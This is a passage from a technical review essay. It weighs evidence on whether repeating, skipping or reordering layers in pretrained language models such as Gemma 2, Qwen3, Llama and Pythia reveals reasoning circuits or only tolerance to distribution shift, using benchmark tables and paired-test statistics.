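Lys and colleagues chose a block for each model by running another sweep on WinoGrande, this time with uniform averaging. The best block in Gemma 2 2B was layers 10 to 13, and the other models' best blocks also lay at roughly 40% to 60% of their depth. They then kept each model's block fixed across all the benchmarks, which were WinoGrande, ARC (school science questions in an easy and a challenge set), GSM8K, HellaSwag (choosing the likeliest continuation of a passage) and MMLU (knowledge of 57 subjects).

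The table gives the original scores with their standard errors, and the change in points under each method. The standard errors under each method differ from the original ones by at most 0.02.

| Benchmark | Model | Original | Uniform | Moving average | Auto-alignment | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande | Gemma 2B | 68.75 ± 1.30 | +0.78 | +0.31 | +0.23 | −0.24 |
| | Gemma 9B | 77.35 ± 1.18 | +0.08 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
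| | Llama 8B | 76.16 ± 1.20 | +0.48 | +0.24 | −0.07 | −0.23 |
| ARC Easy | Gemma 2B | 80.30 ± 0.82 | −0.29 | −0.12 | −0.08 | −0.46 |
| | Gemma 9B | 87.84 ± 0.67 | 0.00 | +0.04 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| | Llama 8B | 77.69 ± 0.85 | −0.38 | −0.29 | −0.08 | −0.12 |
| ARC Challenge | Gemma 2B | 52.82 ± 1.46 | +0.59 | +0.08 | +0.17 | −0.17 |
| | Gemma 9B | 67.75 ± 1.37 | +0.34 | +0.34 | −0.17 | −0.26 |
| | Llama 8B | 59.73 ± 1.43 | −0.09 | 0.00 | +0.34 | −0.09 |
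| GSM8K | Gemma 2B | 25.02 ± 1.19 | +0.98 | +1.36 | +1.06 | −0.23 |
| | Gemma 9B | 68.46 ± 1.28 | +0.06 | −0.07 | −0.15 | −0.13 |
| HellaSwag | Gemma 2B | 74.51 ± 0.43 | +0.19 | +0.13 | +0.09 | −0.01 |
| | Gemma 9B | 82.41 ± 0.38 | +0.12 | +0.01 | +0.01 | +0.01 |
| | Llama 8B | 82.14 ± 0.38 | +0.16 | +0.17 | +0.17 | 0.00 |
| MMLU | Gemma 2B | 53.93 ± 3.57 | +0.56 | +0.42 | +0.20 | +0.04 |
| | Gemma 9B | 72.17 ± 3.11 | +0.25 | +0.06 | +0.01 | +0.03 |
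| | Llama 8B | 34.50 ± 3.47 | −0.55 | −0.51 | −0.44 | −0.76 |

On WinoGrande, uniform averaging raised Gemma 2B from 68.75 ± 1.30 to 69.53 ± 1.29. The largest gain in the table is on GSM8K, where the moving average raised the same model from 25.02 ± 1.19 to 26.38 ± 1.21. Even this gain of 1.36 points is less than one standard error of the difference, which is 1.70 points if we treat the two runs as separate samples.

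That comparison is too pessimistic, because both versions of the model answered the same questions. A paired test uses only the questions that exactly one version got right. WinoGrande has 1,267 questions, so the gain of 0.78 points is ten questions. If looping fixed ten answers and broke none, the probability of a split at least that lopsided arising by chance would be about 0.002. If it fixed 30 and broke 20, the probability would be about 0.2, and if it fixed 100 and broke 90, about 0.5. The paper reports only the totals, so any of these is possible.

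Scores on generated answers can also change for trivial reasons. Sukthanker and Cameron found that just grouping the questions into different batches changed a model's score on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, by up to 1.2 points.

The WinoGrande gains have a further problem that the other benchmarks don't, because Lys and colleagues used WinoGrande to choose the layers. If looping did nothing but change 14 answers at random, each as likely to improve as to get worse, the net gain would have a standard deviation of about 3.7 questions. The luckiest of 200 independent configurations would then gain about ten questions, and the best block gained ten.

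Without WinoGrande, uniform averaging raised Gemma's score in eight cases, lowered it in one and left it unchanged in one. Chance would produce a split at least as uneven as eight to one, in either direction, about 4% of the time. Llama had one gain and three losses. Across all three models, there were nine gains and four losses, and chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 27% of the time. There may be a small real benefit in Gemma, but the evidence for one in pretrained transformers generally is weak.

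Llama's MMLU results deserve little weight. Its original score of 34.50% is far below the smaller Gemma's 53.93%, though Llama outscores Gemma on WinoGrande, ARC Challenge and HellaSwag. As with Devstral, a baseline this low suggests a problem with the prompt or the scoring.

### What the noise control rules out

For the control, Lys and colleagues replaced the change produced by looping with random noise of the same magnitude. Noise scored lower than uniform averaging in 14 of the 17 rows, tied in two and scored higher in one. It also scored lower than the original model in 11 rows. They conclude that the gains come from coherent refinement, not merely from a disturbance of that size.

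The noise control counts against one explanation that the tolerance reading offers for gains, which is that any slight disturbance can raise a score by turning a few near misses into correct answers. On GSM8K, Gemma 2B got 13 to 18 more answers right with the three kinds of looping, and three fewer with noise. But the paper describes the control in one sentence and does not say whether the scores are averaged over several draws of noise, so a difference of three answers in either direction means little.

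Random noise also disturbs the model little for its size. Gemma 2 2B's residual stream has 2,304 dimensions, and a random vector spreads its length over all of them, so its component along any given direction is typically 1/√2304, or 1/48, of the total. Noise of length 4 therefore moves a given feature by only about 0.08, whereas a second pass that changes the stream by the same length could move one feature by the full 4. We should expect noise to neither help nor hurt much, as with Tuomi's random edit in Phi-2, and its largest effect in the table is a loss of 0.76 points.

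Noise with the same magnitude as a real update can still differ from it in other ways. A real update may point partly along the stream, and updates to different tokens may share a common direction. Real updates also have their own covariance, varying a lot along some directions and hardly at all along others. Plain random noise has none of this structure. Noise with the right mean and covariance would be a harder test because it would push the stream in directions that later layers respond to.

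The control also does not rule out that the second pass only amplifies the first. *TAPIOCA* (2026), a study of pruning, shows that scaling alone can change a score. It multiplied one layer's contribution to the residual stream by a constant and found that a model's MMLU accuracy rose steadily as the constant fell. This was a favourable case, because a search had already picked the layer for removal, and the scaling went down instead of up. But the gain involved no extra pass, and comparing loops with random noise would not reveal an effect of scaling.

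The control also doesn't test the tolerance reading's prediction about the map. To test it, Lys and colleagues would have needed to add noise at every block and compare the losses with those from plain looping. They report noise results only for the block they had chosen in each model, where looping worked unusually well.

### Smaller steps in Qwen models

Other training-free studies from 2026 also found that limiting how much a loop changes the stream makes looping safer, and they help explain why. Chen and colleagues use a method called damping, which runs the block K times but adds only 1/K of its update on each pass. With two passes, the block adds half of each update. If the two updates are the same, the stream ends exactly where it would have in the original model.

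They tried this and many variants on layers 12 to 15 of Qwen3-1.7B, with an average over 16 tasks as the score. One of the variants appears to be uniform averaging after one extra pass. The middle column shows how far each method would move the exit state if every pass added the same update:

| Method | Extra displacement, in block updates | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0 | 55.60 |
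| Two half-strength passes | 0 | 56.11 |
| Uniform averaging, one extra pass | 0.5 | 55.60 |
| Two full passes, stream length held fixed | 1, before rescaling | 52.30 |

Uniform averaging scored 55.599 and the original model 55.598, so here the correction removed the damage but produced no gain. The full second pass lowered the score by more than three points even though the experimenters held the stream's length constant. Holding the length constant didn't improve the half-strength passes either, which scored 56.06 with it and 56.11 without. Lys and colleagues had named a change in the stream's scale as one likely source of the shift. At least in this model, direction matters much more than scale, as we would expect from a pre-norm design.

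When the extra displacement is small, however, the score does not change consistently with its size. A different mixture with an extra displacement of 0.4 gained 0.29 points, while one with no net displacement lost 0.49. Chen and colleagues warn that the 16-task average is unreliable for differences of less than a point.

They also tested their own version of Lys's uniform averaging with more passes, and performance began to drop at about six. If every pass adds the same update, six passes in total displace the stream by 1.45 extra updates under uniform averaging and by 5 under plain looping. Plain looping lost 17.71 points at six passes. Averaging seems to delay the damage, as a smaller displacement would.

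The paper reports conflicting results for two plain passes, the case closest to a duplication sweep. One figure shows plain looping getting worse with every added pass, but a table lists a gain of 0.51 points for two passes. Elsewhere, the paper reports the same gain for damped looping, so the table entry may be a copying error.

#### Is it better integration?

Chen and colleagues explain their gains by treating the block as one coarse step along a smooth path, which smaller steps follow more accurately. Their own results count against this. Three more accurate integration methods all scored lower than simple half-steps, by 0.65 to 0.92 points. In a toy network trained to illustrate the idea, two half-steps raised the error from the unmodified network's 0.015 to 0.36, and two full passes raised it to 2.88. The later layers had learned to use the output of one coarse step, so following the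 path more accurately did not help.

This fits the tolerance reading, because staying close to the states that later layers received in training protects the score. That reading does not explain the gains, some of which may come from selection. According to the main text, the method needed no tuning for individual benchmarks, but an appendix describes a search over about 720 combinations of settings and benchmarks. Two blocks that gained about a point on the 16 tasks lost more than a point on a larger MMLU test, and the main results omit them.

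Their best evidence is a test on Qwen3-30B-A3B, for which they chose the layers in advance. Accuracy rose on all eight benchmarks in the main table, by between 0.19 and 1.14 points. The full run covered 19 tasks, but the appendix shows only those where at least one of two methods gained. Even so, it includes a loss of 1.51 points on a set of hard science questions.

#### Qwen3-8B and the place to loop

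Sukthanker and Cameron found the contrast between plain and damped looping again in Qwen3-8B. Repeating seven middle layers without damping cut its MATH-500 score from about 76% to 54.0%, and damping removed the loss. In their paired test, a damped loop raised the GSM8K score from 89.4% to 91.4% (p = 0.06) and the MATH-500 score by 0.6 points (p = 0.74). Other loops brought significant gains in this model, but results at 1.7 and 14 billion parameters were small and mostly not significant.

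Sukthanker and Cameron also show how a loop can appear to improve a model by making it less confident. Trained chat models tend to put too much probability on their top-ranked token, so flattening the distribution improves their average prediction of text. One loop in Qwen3-1.7B lowered perplexity by 17.1%, but dividing the original model's logits by a constant, with no loop, lowered it by 27.4%. When they gave each model its own best constant, the looped model's perplexity was 12.2% higher than the original's, and its MATH-500 score was nine points lower.

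With this correction, perplexity predicted well where a loop would help. Moving a damped seven-layer loop through 17 positions in Qwen3-8B destroyed the model's performance when the block started in the first seven layers, helped when it started between layers 8 and 16, and had no effect or did harm when it started later. Corrected perplexity ranked the positions in nearly the same order as three benchmarks did, with a correlation of 0.90. The broad pattern of where loops help therefore doesn't depend on giving the model a particular kind of reasoning problem, and tolerance explains this more easily than circuits for specific tasks do.

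The best block to loop was near the middle in Qwen3, as in the work of Chen and colleagues and of Lys and colleagues, but at the start in two untuned Qwen3.5 models. The best blocks there were layers 1 to 8 in the 4B model and layers 0 to 7 in the 9B model, and looping blocks that started at layers 13 to 20 made perplexity worse than not looping. Ng's best blocks in the larger Qwen3.5-27B were in the middle. Size, training and the choice of score could all contribute to this difference. If models generally reasoned in their middle layers and repetition revealed where, we would not expect the best position to vary like this.

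### Why other sweeps found gains

Lys and colleagues found no helpful block with plain looping, whereas Ng and others found many in their sweeps. Both results can be right because the experiments differ in several ways.

The most obvious explanation is the number of passes. Three passes add two extra updates, while duplication adds one, and a block that gives a small gain with one extra update could easily give a loss with two. Model size is a less convincing explanation. Gemma 2 2B is smaller than any of Ng's models, but the full sweep of Qwen3-4B showed gains in many places, and *CircuitProbe* reported more benefit in small models than in large ones.

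The tasks also differ. Resolving a pronoun probably takes fewer steps than finding a cube root, so extra depth may help less. In WinoGrande, the software compares the probabilities of the two options instead of having the model write an answer, so looping can't raise the score by fixing the answer's format or completing a number, as it may have done for Devstral and in Ng's arithmetic test. Lys and colleagues found the largest gain on GSM8K, the only one of their benchmarks where the model has to write out its answer.

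Normalisation may matter too. Gemma 2 normalises each sublayer's output as well as its input:

```
u = h + Norm'(Attention(Norm(h)))
```

The second normalisation gives the update a length that depends mainly on learned weights. In a plain pre-norm model, a sublayer can write a smaller update on the second pass if the first pass has already done its work. Gemma 2 rescales each sublayer's output to roughly the usual length, so each extra pass may change the residual stream about as much as the first. Lys and colleagues expected the extra normalisation to make looping more stable, and their corrected loops did work better in Gemma than in Llama. But the two families differ in many other ways, and the paper reports a plain sweep only for Gemma 2 2B.

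Plain repetition can raise or lower accuracy, even within one model. *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026) reports that running layers 18 to 22 of Qwen3-8B twice raised its accuracy on part of MMLU-Pro, although that block was the best of a sweep on the same questions. The same model lost about 22 points on MATH-500 when Sukthanker and Cameron repeated layers 13 to 19.

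Selection can raise scores much more when the layers are chosen separately for each question. Li, Li and Zhou (2025), in *Skip a Layer or Loop it?*, chose which layers to skip or repeat for each test question. According to *Dynamic Routing as a New Dimension for Test-time Versatility of LLMs* (2026), their search had access to the right answer. Suppose a model gets a four-option question wrong, and each altered version has an independent one-in-four chance of getting it right. At least one of ten versions would then succeed 94% of the time, even if none of them reasoned any better. Such a search shows that some order of layers produces the right answer, but not that the model could have found that order without being told the answer.

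A plain sweep of Gemma 2 2B with two passes instead of three would remove one of the differences from Ng's experiments. If looping the middle layers still lowered the WinoGrande score, running Ng's arithmetic questions on the same configurations would show whether the task or the model was responsible.

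## Do skipping, swapping and repeating layers point to the same places?

Besides repeating a trained model's layers, researchers have deleted them, swapped neighbouring ones, shuffled long stretches of the stack and run layers in parallel. If a duplication sweep locates the computation behind an answer, these other changes should point to the same layers, once we allow for the damage each change does by itself.

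Skipping and repeating can point to the same layers but have opposite effects on the score. If a task needs the work that a block does, skipping the block should lower the score, and on the mechanism reading, repeating it should raise the score. On the tolerance reading, skipping and repeating should do harm in the same places. So if both ruin a model when applied to its first few layers, that is what the tolerance reading predicts.

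### Six ways to run the middle of Llama 2

Sun, Pickett and colleagues (2024), in *Transformer Layers as Painters*, compared more kinds of disturbance than anyone else covered here. (This is not the group that described the curse of depth.) They compare the layers to painters who pass a canvas down a line, each adding a few strokes. Their main models were Llama 2 7B, which has 32 layers, and BERT-Large, an older 24-layer model that reads text in both directions. They left the first and last layers unchanged, altered how the layers in between ran, and gradually widened the range of layers they altered. For Llama, they took the median score over five benchmarks, scaled so that 0 matches guessing and 1 matches the original model.

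Much of their ranking follows from simple addition. Suppose the stream has length 10 and each of seven middle layers adds its own perpendicular update of length 2, whatever input it receives. The last column compares the direction of the resulting stream with its direction in the original model:

| Rank in the experiment | Variant | What the stream receives | Cosine with the original |
|---|---|---|---|
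| 1 (best) | Layers in parallel, outputs averaged, looped three times | 3/7 of every update | 0.97 |
| 2 | Random order | Every update | 1.00 |
| 3 | Reverse order | Every update | 1.00 |
| 4 | Layers in parallel, outputs averaged, one pass | 1/7 of every update | 0.92 |
| 5 | Skip all seven | Nothing | 0.88 |
| 6 (worst) | Replace all seven with the centre layer | One update seven times | 0.66 |

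The toy model includes no information about what any layer computes, yet it orders the variants correctly apart from the looped one and the tie between the two reorderings. How far a variant turns the stream therefore seems to explain a good deal of the harm, as we would expect under the tolerance reading.

Addition may also explain why looping the parallel layers helped. Sun and colleagues had reasoned that a layer might contribute only on a later loop, after receiving what other layers had added, just as a painter of wheels may wait until she sees a car body. But averaging the outputs of k layers keeps only 1/k of their combined update, and k loops would restore the full amount even if no layer depended on another's output. In the experiment, the best number of loops was roughly proportional to the number of parallel layers, except when nearly the whole stack ran in parallel.

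The toy model fails on reordering because real layers respond to what earlier layers wrote. Scores on GSM8K and ARC fell most steeply under most of the variants. Sun and colleagues suggest that reasoning tasks depend more on layer order than tasks such as HellaSwag do. That would be evidence of multi-step computation within a single pass, and it is the paper's best support for the mechanism reading.

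Part of the GSM8K loss may simply come from small errors adding up over long answers. In one example, the model with parallel layers set up every calculation correctly but worked out 42 × 3 as 142. If a disturbance leaves each token with a 99% chance of being right, a 100-token answer will be entirely right only 37% of the time. This can't explain the steep fall on ARC, which is multiple choice.

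### Replacing layers is not inserting a second pass

The worst variant, which the paper calls Middle Repeat, skips most of the layers in the stretch it changes, whereas a duplication sweep keeps every layer and adds repeats. If the stretch is layers 13 to 19, Middle Repeat runs layer 16 seven times and skips the other six layers, while configuration (13, 20) in a duplication sweep runs all seven layers twice.

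Sun and colleagues conclude from the collapse under Middle Repeat that the middle layers perform different functions. That may well be true, but skipping the same layers also removes those functions and does much less harm, so the extra harm must come from the copies that replace the layers in Middle Repeat.

Sun and colleagues give a similar explanation in the appendix. When they skipped a few middle layers of Llama 2 7B, the hidden states kept the original pattern of similarities between layers. When they replaced those layers with copies of the centre layer, the states drifted apart and their variance rose sharply in the last two layers. They compare this to a painter who adds wheels to the same canvas several times, until it no longer resembles anything the later painters trained on. This is a distribution-shift explanation of the damage from repetition, published almost two years before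 Ng's posts on reasoning circuits.

In the toy model, running all seven layers twice gives a cosine of 0.95 with the original, compared with 0.88 for skipping them and 0.66 for seven runs of one layer. The second pass adds as much as skipping removes, but it turns the stream less because the stream already points partly in the direction of what is added. Chen and colleagues cite earlier work showing that middle layers can be skipped, swapped or repeated without catastrophe. For repetition, whether this holds depends on how many times one layer runs and whether the others still run.

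Sun and colleagues also tested whether repeating layers of Llama 2 7B two and three times could improve on the original model, but it did not. The result resembles the plain sweep of Gemma 2 2B more than the sweeps of Qwen models.

### Deleting one layer, or swapping two

Researchers knew that image networks with residual connections could still work after losing a layer before anyone tried removing one from a transformer. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023; *Tuned Lens* for short) reports what may be the first such test on transformers. Only the first layer was crucial, and deleting any other layer raised perplexity almost imperceptibly.

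In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024) extended the test to five families of models with 124 million to 6.9 billion parameters. At each depth they deleted a layer or swapped it with its neighbour, then compared predictions on a million tokens of varied text. The altered models kept 72% to 95% of their original accuracy at predicting the next token. Changing the first layer was catastrophic in every model, as was swapping the last two layers in some. In the middle, swapping did less harm than deleting, which is what we would expect if the layers' contributions add together, since a swap removes none of them.

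Deleting and swapping layers thus produce the same pattern as duplicating them, with fragile ends and a robust middle. Deletion removes a layer's work, swapping only changes when it happens, and duplication adds more of it, but all three cause distribution shift. Lad and colleagues partly attribute the worst case, deleting the first layer, to this shift. They regard that layer as an extension of the embedding and say that deleting it throws the rest of the network off distribution.

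If the middle layers carried out a procedure in which every step is necessary, deleting one of them should hurt performance a lot. A defender of circuits could reply that most tokens in ordinary text need no reasoning, so a broken reasoning circuit would hardly affect average performance. The steep drops in Llama 2's scores on GSM8K and ARC make this reply reasonable. The middle layers' robustness is then evidence about ordinary prediction, and the pattern from a duplication sweep on hard questions still needs its own explanation.

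### One deletion gives two maps

Even a single disturbance can point to different places, depending on what the experimenter measures. Csordás and colleagues skipped each layer of Llama 3.1 70B in turn, mostly on ten GSM8K problems, and recorded how much every later layer changed what it added to the stream. If c(l) is the usual contribution of layer l and c′(l) is its contribution after the skip, the effect is

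```
effect on layer l = ‖c(l) − c′(l)‖ / ‖c(l)‖
```

A value of 0 means that layer l's contribution didn't change, and a value of 1 means that it changed by as much as its own length. Layers in the first half of the model had large effects on later layers, and those in the second half had small ones. But when Csordás and colleagues measured the change in the output probabilities instead, the later layers were about as important as the earlier ones.

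The two maps are consistent if the second half of the model mostly refines the prediction for the current token, and its layers write to the output but rarely build on each other. In a further test that supports this, the experimenters skipped a layer only for earlier tokens and looked at the effect on later ones. Skipping layers in the second half had little effect, apart from a few at the very top.

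The size of each layer's update explains some of the contrast. Updates shrink sharply relative to the length of the residual stream vector near the middle of the model, so removing an early layer changes the stream's direction more than removing a later one. The typical direction of the updates changes at the same depth. Many layers before that point add updates that point partly opposite to the stream, which erases some of its content. Later layers strengthen what is already there, so running them a second time should mostly amplify it.

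Ng's best block in Qwen2-72B, (45, 52), starts 56% of the way up the stack. If that model is organised like Llama 3.1 70B, the block lies just past the transition, among layers that hardly depend on each other. That would help explain why repeating it is safe, but it would be a strange place to find steps that only work in sequence.

Csordás and colleagues also looked for pairs of layers that depend directly on each other. They removed one layer's contribution from the input of another without letting the change spread. They found few strong pairs, and the two layers in a pair were not always close together. A duplication sweep repeats only runs of consecutive layers, so if a mechanism is spread over distant layers, the sweep would either miss part of it or also repeat all the layers in between.

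Models did not use deeper layers for harder problems either. The depth at which layers mattered stayed about the same across the difficulty levels of a maths dataset and across questions that chain different numbers of facts. The follow-up *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) also finds that Qwen 2.5 models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters underuse their depth, including versions trained to reason at length, but acknowledges that measures of effective depth still need better validation. If models don't use more layers for longer chains of reasoning, repeating layers is less likely to help by continuing the chain. It might still help by refining a result the model already has.

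### Skipping and repeating the same blocks

*Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* makes the most direct comparison. It skips each block of Qwen3-8B in one sweep and repeats each block in another, using the same MMLU-Pro questions for both.

The maps agree near the start of the stack. Accuracy collapses when the model skips or repeats a block that includes layers from both sides of layer 6. A third measurement, which doesn't alter the model's computation, converts the stream after each layer into a next-token distribution. These distributions also change sharply at layer 6. Sukthanker and Cameron found that damped loops in the same model destroyed its performance when they began in the first seven layers. This agreement makes it believable that the boundary separates different kinds of hidden state, but it doesn't show that the layers on either side compute the answers.

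The maps for skipping and repeating differ in the higher layers. Skipping is roughly harmless after layer 25, but the best block to repeat was layers 18 to 22, where skipping still hurts performance. This is the negative-image pattern that the mechanism reading predicts. It also limits Chen and colleagues' redundancy argument, because the layers safest to remove were not the ones that helped most when repeated. However, the gain from repeating layers 18 to 22 is the best result of a whole sweep, and the paper calls its evidence correlational.

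In a 2026 follow-up to their earlier work, Li and colleagues searched for the best choice of layers separately for each question. They found that programs that only repeat layers beat programs that only skip them, and that combining the two was better still. *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* reproduced this in six models, but its results also give two reasons to doubt that repetition adds useful computation. The altered models corrected a wrong answer about 1.5 times as often when it was close to the right one, and on MMLU-Pro the successful programs were fitted to the position of the correct option rather than its content. Both findings suggest that many of the corrected answers were near misses that a disturbance happened to change to the right answer. Repetition could then win simply because it does less damage than skipping, which leaves more working models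 for the search to try.

Undoing a single edit in a successful program usually made the answer wrong again. This doesn't distinguish a circuit with necessary parts from a lucky combination of edits, which would be just as fragile.

### Gains from the first layers

*Layer Duplication in LLMs* (Eyal, Dershowitz and Bar, 2025) conflicts most sharply with the whole-layer sweeps. It reports the largest gains at the start of the stack, where many of those sweeps find damage. The paper describes its method as duplicating attention layers, meaning the attention sublayer alone.

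They used four Pythia research models with 70 million to 1 billion parameters. They duplicated one layer at a time, with up to 16 repeats, and tested each model on ten BIG-Bench tasks with a few worked examples in the prompt. Adding one copy of a layer in the first tenth of the stack raised scores by 8.8% on average. Duplicating middle layers gave mixed results, and duplicating late layers mostly lowered scores. In a more limited test on larger models, duplicating the first layer raised scores by 8.4% in Pythia 6.9B and 6.8% in Llama 3.1 8B.

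These are relative gains, and some of the tasks have few questions. One has 39, so a model that gets ten right gains 10% from one more correct answer. Duplicating the first layer of Pythia 160M raised the score from 0.25 to 0.34 on picking the odd word out of a list, a gain of about eight questions out of 86. It also raised the score from 0.38 to 0.44 on finding the meaning that a set of words shares, a gain of three questions out of 50. The paper elsewhere gives the first gain as 7%, which doesn't match these scores in either percentage points or relative terms. Its comparison of tasks also reports the best of four settings for each model, which favours lucky results.

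Formatting can't explain the gains, because the software compares the probabilities of the listed answers, as on WinoGrande. Two larger models had similar averages, which makes luck a less convincing explanation for the whole effect.

#### What the attention maps show

To explain the gains, Eyal and colleagues compared attention weights in Pythia 160M before and after duplicating its first layer. In the odd-word task, they expected the words that belong together to attend less to the odd one. This happened in most heads, and those words also attended more to the word that the original model had wrongly chosen. In the shared-meaning task, the correct answer attended more to the given words and the wrong answer attended less.

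The attention changes make sense for each task, but the analysis covers only questions that the original model got wrong and the duplicated model got right. If attention is related to the answer, a switch from a wrong word to the right one should usually come with attention changes that favour the right one, whatever caused the switch. Random noise that happened to correct the same answers might produce similar attention maps. A useful comparison would be questions where duplication broke a correct answer. If duplication really improves attention, those questions should not simply show the same changes in reverse.

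### A different mechanism or a different shift?

Eyal and colleagues may have copied whole layers rather than only attention. They describe replacing "layer i" with consecutive copies, and they estimate that this adds up to 1/N to the running time of a model with N layers, which is the time a whole extra layer would take. If they did copy whole layers, the disagreement has nothing to do with attention.

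If they did copy only attention, the shift should usually be smaller. *Uncovering the Redundancy in Transformers via a Unified Study of Layer Dropping* reports that Llama 3 70B lost only 1.8% of its performance when half its attention sublayers were dropped, while dropping feed-forward sublayers was catastrophic. It attributes this partly to the small updates that attention writes to the residual stream. If so, copying an attention sublayer would disturb the stream less than copying a whole layer.

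A small shift can explain why duplication did little harm, but not why duplicating early layers improved results and duplicating late ones worsened them. In Llama 3.1 70B, Csordás and colleagues found that attention's relative contribution drops especially sharply in the second half of the layers. If Pythia is similar, copying early attention changes the residual stream more than copying late attention, so it should do more harm if only the size of the shift matters. Repeating early layers could plausibly have a real benefit. Lad and colleagues found heads in early layers that join the pieces of a word, and a small model might benefit from repeating this step, particularly on tasks about the meanings of single words.

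But the experiments differ in too many other ways to settle the question. The sweeps where repeating early layers did damage mostly repeated blocks of several layers, and repeating layer 2 or layer 5 alone had helped in Qwen3-4B. Pythia is also unusual in running its attention and feed-forward sublayers in parallel, and Sun and colleagues found it less robust to rearrangement than Llama 2 or Mistral. A fair test would separately copy the first layer's attention sublayer, its feed-forward sublayer and the whole layer, in both Pythia and a Qwen model, on the same questions.

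### Agreement after allowing for damage

Skipping, swapping and repeating layers are mostly harmful at the same places in a network. Testing more kinds of disturbance doesn't strengthen the case for circuits, because they may all disrupt the network for the same reason. To locate a computation, an experimenter would first have to predict each disturbance's effect from general damage alone, for example from the rise in perplexity on ordinary text, and then compare the part of each effect that the prediction doesn't explain.

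Suppose two blocks raise perplexity equally when skipped, and equally when repeated. Skipping the first lowers the arithmetic score by 12 points and repeating it raises the score by 3, while skipping the second lowers the score by 4 and repeating it doesn't raise it. General fragility can't explain that difference. If the blocks don't differ this way on emotion ratings, and the pattern holds on new questions, the first block probably does something that arithmetic in particular depends on. The skip and repeat maps of Qwen3-8B would be a good place to start, since perplexity curves already exist for that model.

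Disagreement between the maps is not strong evidence against a computation. Skipping a layer can hurt performance even where repeating it doesn't help, because some essential work only needs to be done once. Two layers can also do the same work, so that removing either one does little harm but repeating one still improves performance. But when the maps disagree, we can't use one of them to locate a computation without further evidence.

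Even the negative-image pattern can show only that a layer does useful work and that more of it helps. Showing that the work is reasoning takes other evidence. In Pythia, deleting the first layer is catastrophic and duplicating it seems to help, as the mechanism reading predicts for a layer that computes the answer. Yet the first layer mainly prepares words for the rest of the network.

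## What changes when the duplicated model is trained further

Further training lets a duplicated model's layers adapt to their shifted inputs. If distribution shift caused a drop in score, training should reverse most of it. A drop that remains after long training needs another explanation. But training also changes what the layers compute, so a score above the original model's is harder to interpret than a return to the original score.

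### Removing inputs and retraining

*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* blanks out supposedly important pixels in both the training and test images, then trains five new image classifiers for each setting to separate the effect of lost information from that of unfamiliar input. Because the new networks are trained on blanked images, any remaining loss of accuracy should reflect missing information. With 90% of the pixels removed, retrained networks still reached 63.53% accuracy, compared with 76.68% on intact images. A much steeper drop without retraining would therefore mostly reflect distribution shift.

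Retraining also has limitations. If several features carry the same information, accuracy may not fall until all of them are removed. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) also found that remove-and-retrain scores are biased by how blurry an importance map is.

There is a further difficulty with layers. Removing pixels only takes information away, and no amount of training brings it back. Repeating layers adds computation, and training can find uses for it that the original model never had. The original model is therefore the wrong baseline. A fairer measure is

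```
trained delta = score of the repeated model after training
                − score of the ordinary model after the same training
```

If the sweep measures tolerance to distribution shift, the blocks with the worst score changes before training should recover most, and score changes should vary much less across blocks after training. If it measures mechanism, the best blocks should stay ahead even when shift no longer holds the others back. Training all 3,240 configurations of an 80-layer model is infeasible, but training a dozen well-spaced blocks would show whether the ranking changes.

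### SOLAR: from 32 layers to 48

An early example of training after duplication is a model from the South Korean company Upstage AI. Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *SOLAR 10.7B*, started from the weights of Mistral 7B, which has 32 layers. They made a copy, removed the last eight layers from the original and the first eight from the copy, and joined the two:

```
original without its last 8 layers:   layers 0 to 23
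copy without its first 8 layers:      layers 8 to 31
```

This is configuration (8, 24), except that the second pass has its own copy of the weights. Training can therefore change the second pass without changing the first.

The joined model scored below the original at first, then recovered rapidly during continued pretraining. Kim and colleagues do not report the size of the drop or how long recovery took. They attribute the speed to the modest jump at the seam, where layer 23 feeds into layer 8. Repeating the whole stack would have fed layer 31 into layer 0, and they thought that mismatch might be too large for training to resolve quickly. Their explanation concerns how large a mismatch the model can tolerate. They did not search for a reasoning region, and they removed eight layers from each copy mainly because of hardware limits.

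In the Hacker News thread, dnhkng said SOLAR didn't improve immediately because it duplicated the whole stack, including input-processing layers that should exist only once. But SOLAR has only one copy of each of the first eight and last eight layers. If repeating those layers were the main danger, (8, 24) should have been fairly safe. A defender of circuits could reply that a 16-layer block, half the stack, is too long.

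Recovery does not show that the second pass became useful, because training could restore the old score by teaching the copied layers to write very little. SOLAR did go on to beat Mistral 7B, though, most clearly in maths:

| Benchmark | Mistral 7B | SOLAR 10.7B | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | 59.98 | 61.95 | +1.97 |
| HellaSwag | 83.31 | 84.60 | +1.29 |
| MMLU | 64.16 | 65.48 | +1.32 |
| TruthfulQA | 42.15 | 45.04 | +2.89 |
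| WinoGrande | 78.37 | 83.66 | +5.29 |
| GSM8K | 37.83 | 55.50 | +17.67 |
| Average | 60.97 | 66.04 | +5.07 |

GSM8K accounts for 58% of the total gain. The cause could be the extra layers, the extra training or the choice of training text, and separating these would require a 32-layer Mistral trained on the same text. Another experiment in the paper shows that data alone can raise the GSM8K score. When Kim and colleagues fine-tuned SOLAR to follow instructions, adding a set of synthetic maths questions raised its score from 52.24 to 64.75, with no new layers.

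Duplicating layers does not always lower a model's scores at first. *Mi:dm 2.0 Korea-centric Bilingual Language Models* (2026) describes extending a model of about 8 billion parameters to 48 layers by duplicating layers from the range 7 to 29. The developers looked for layers whose outputs closely resembled their inputs, and the extended model scored about as well as the original before any further training. They take this as a sign that the selection worked, but it may show only that layers with small updates are safe to repeat.

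### The descendants of Ng's model

Other people fine-tuned Ng's 78-billion-parameter model, the one that repeats layers 45 to 51, and got much higher leaderboard scores. Ng lists four descendants, which held the top four places in early 2026:

| Model | Average score |
|---|---|
| Original 72B model | 43.61 |
| Ng's model, with seven layers repeated | 44.75 |
| calme-2.4-rys-78b | 50.77 |
| CalmeRys-78B-Orpo-v0.1 | 51.23 |
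| calme-3.1-instruct-78b | 51.29 |
| calme-3.2-instruct-78b | 52.08 |

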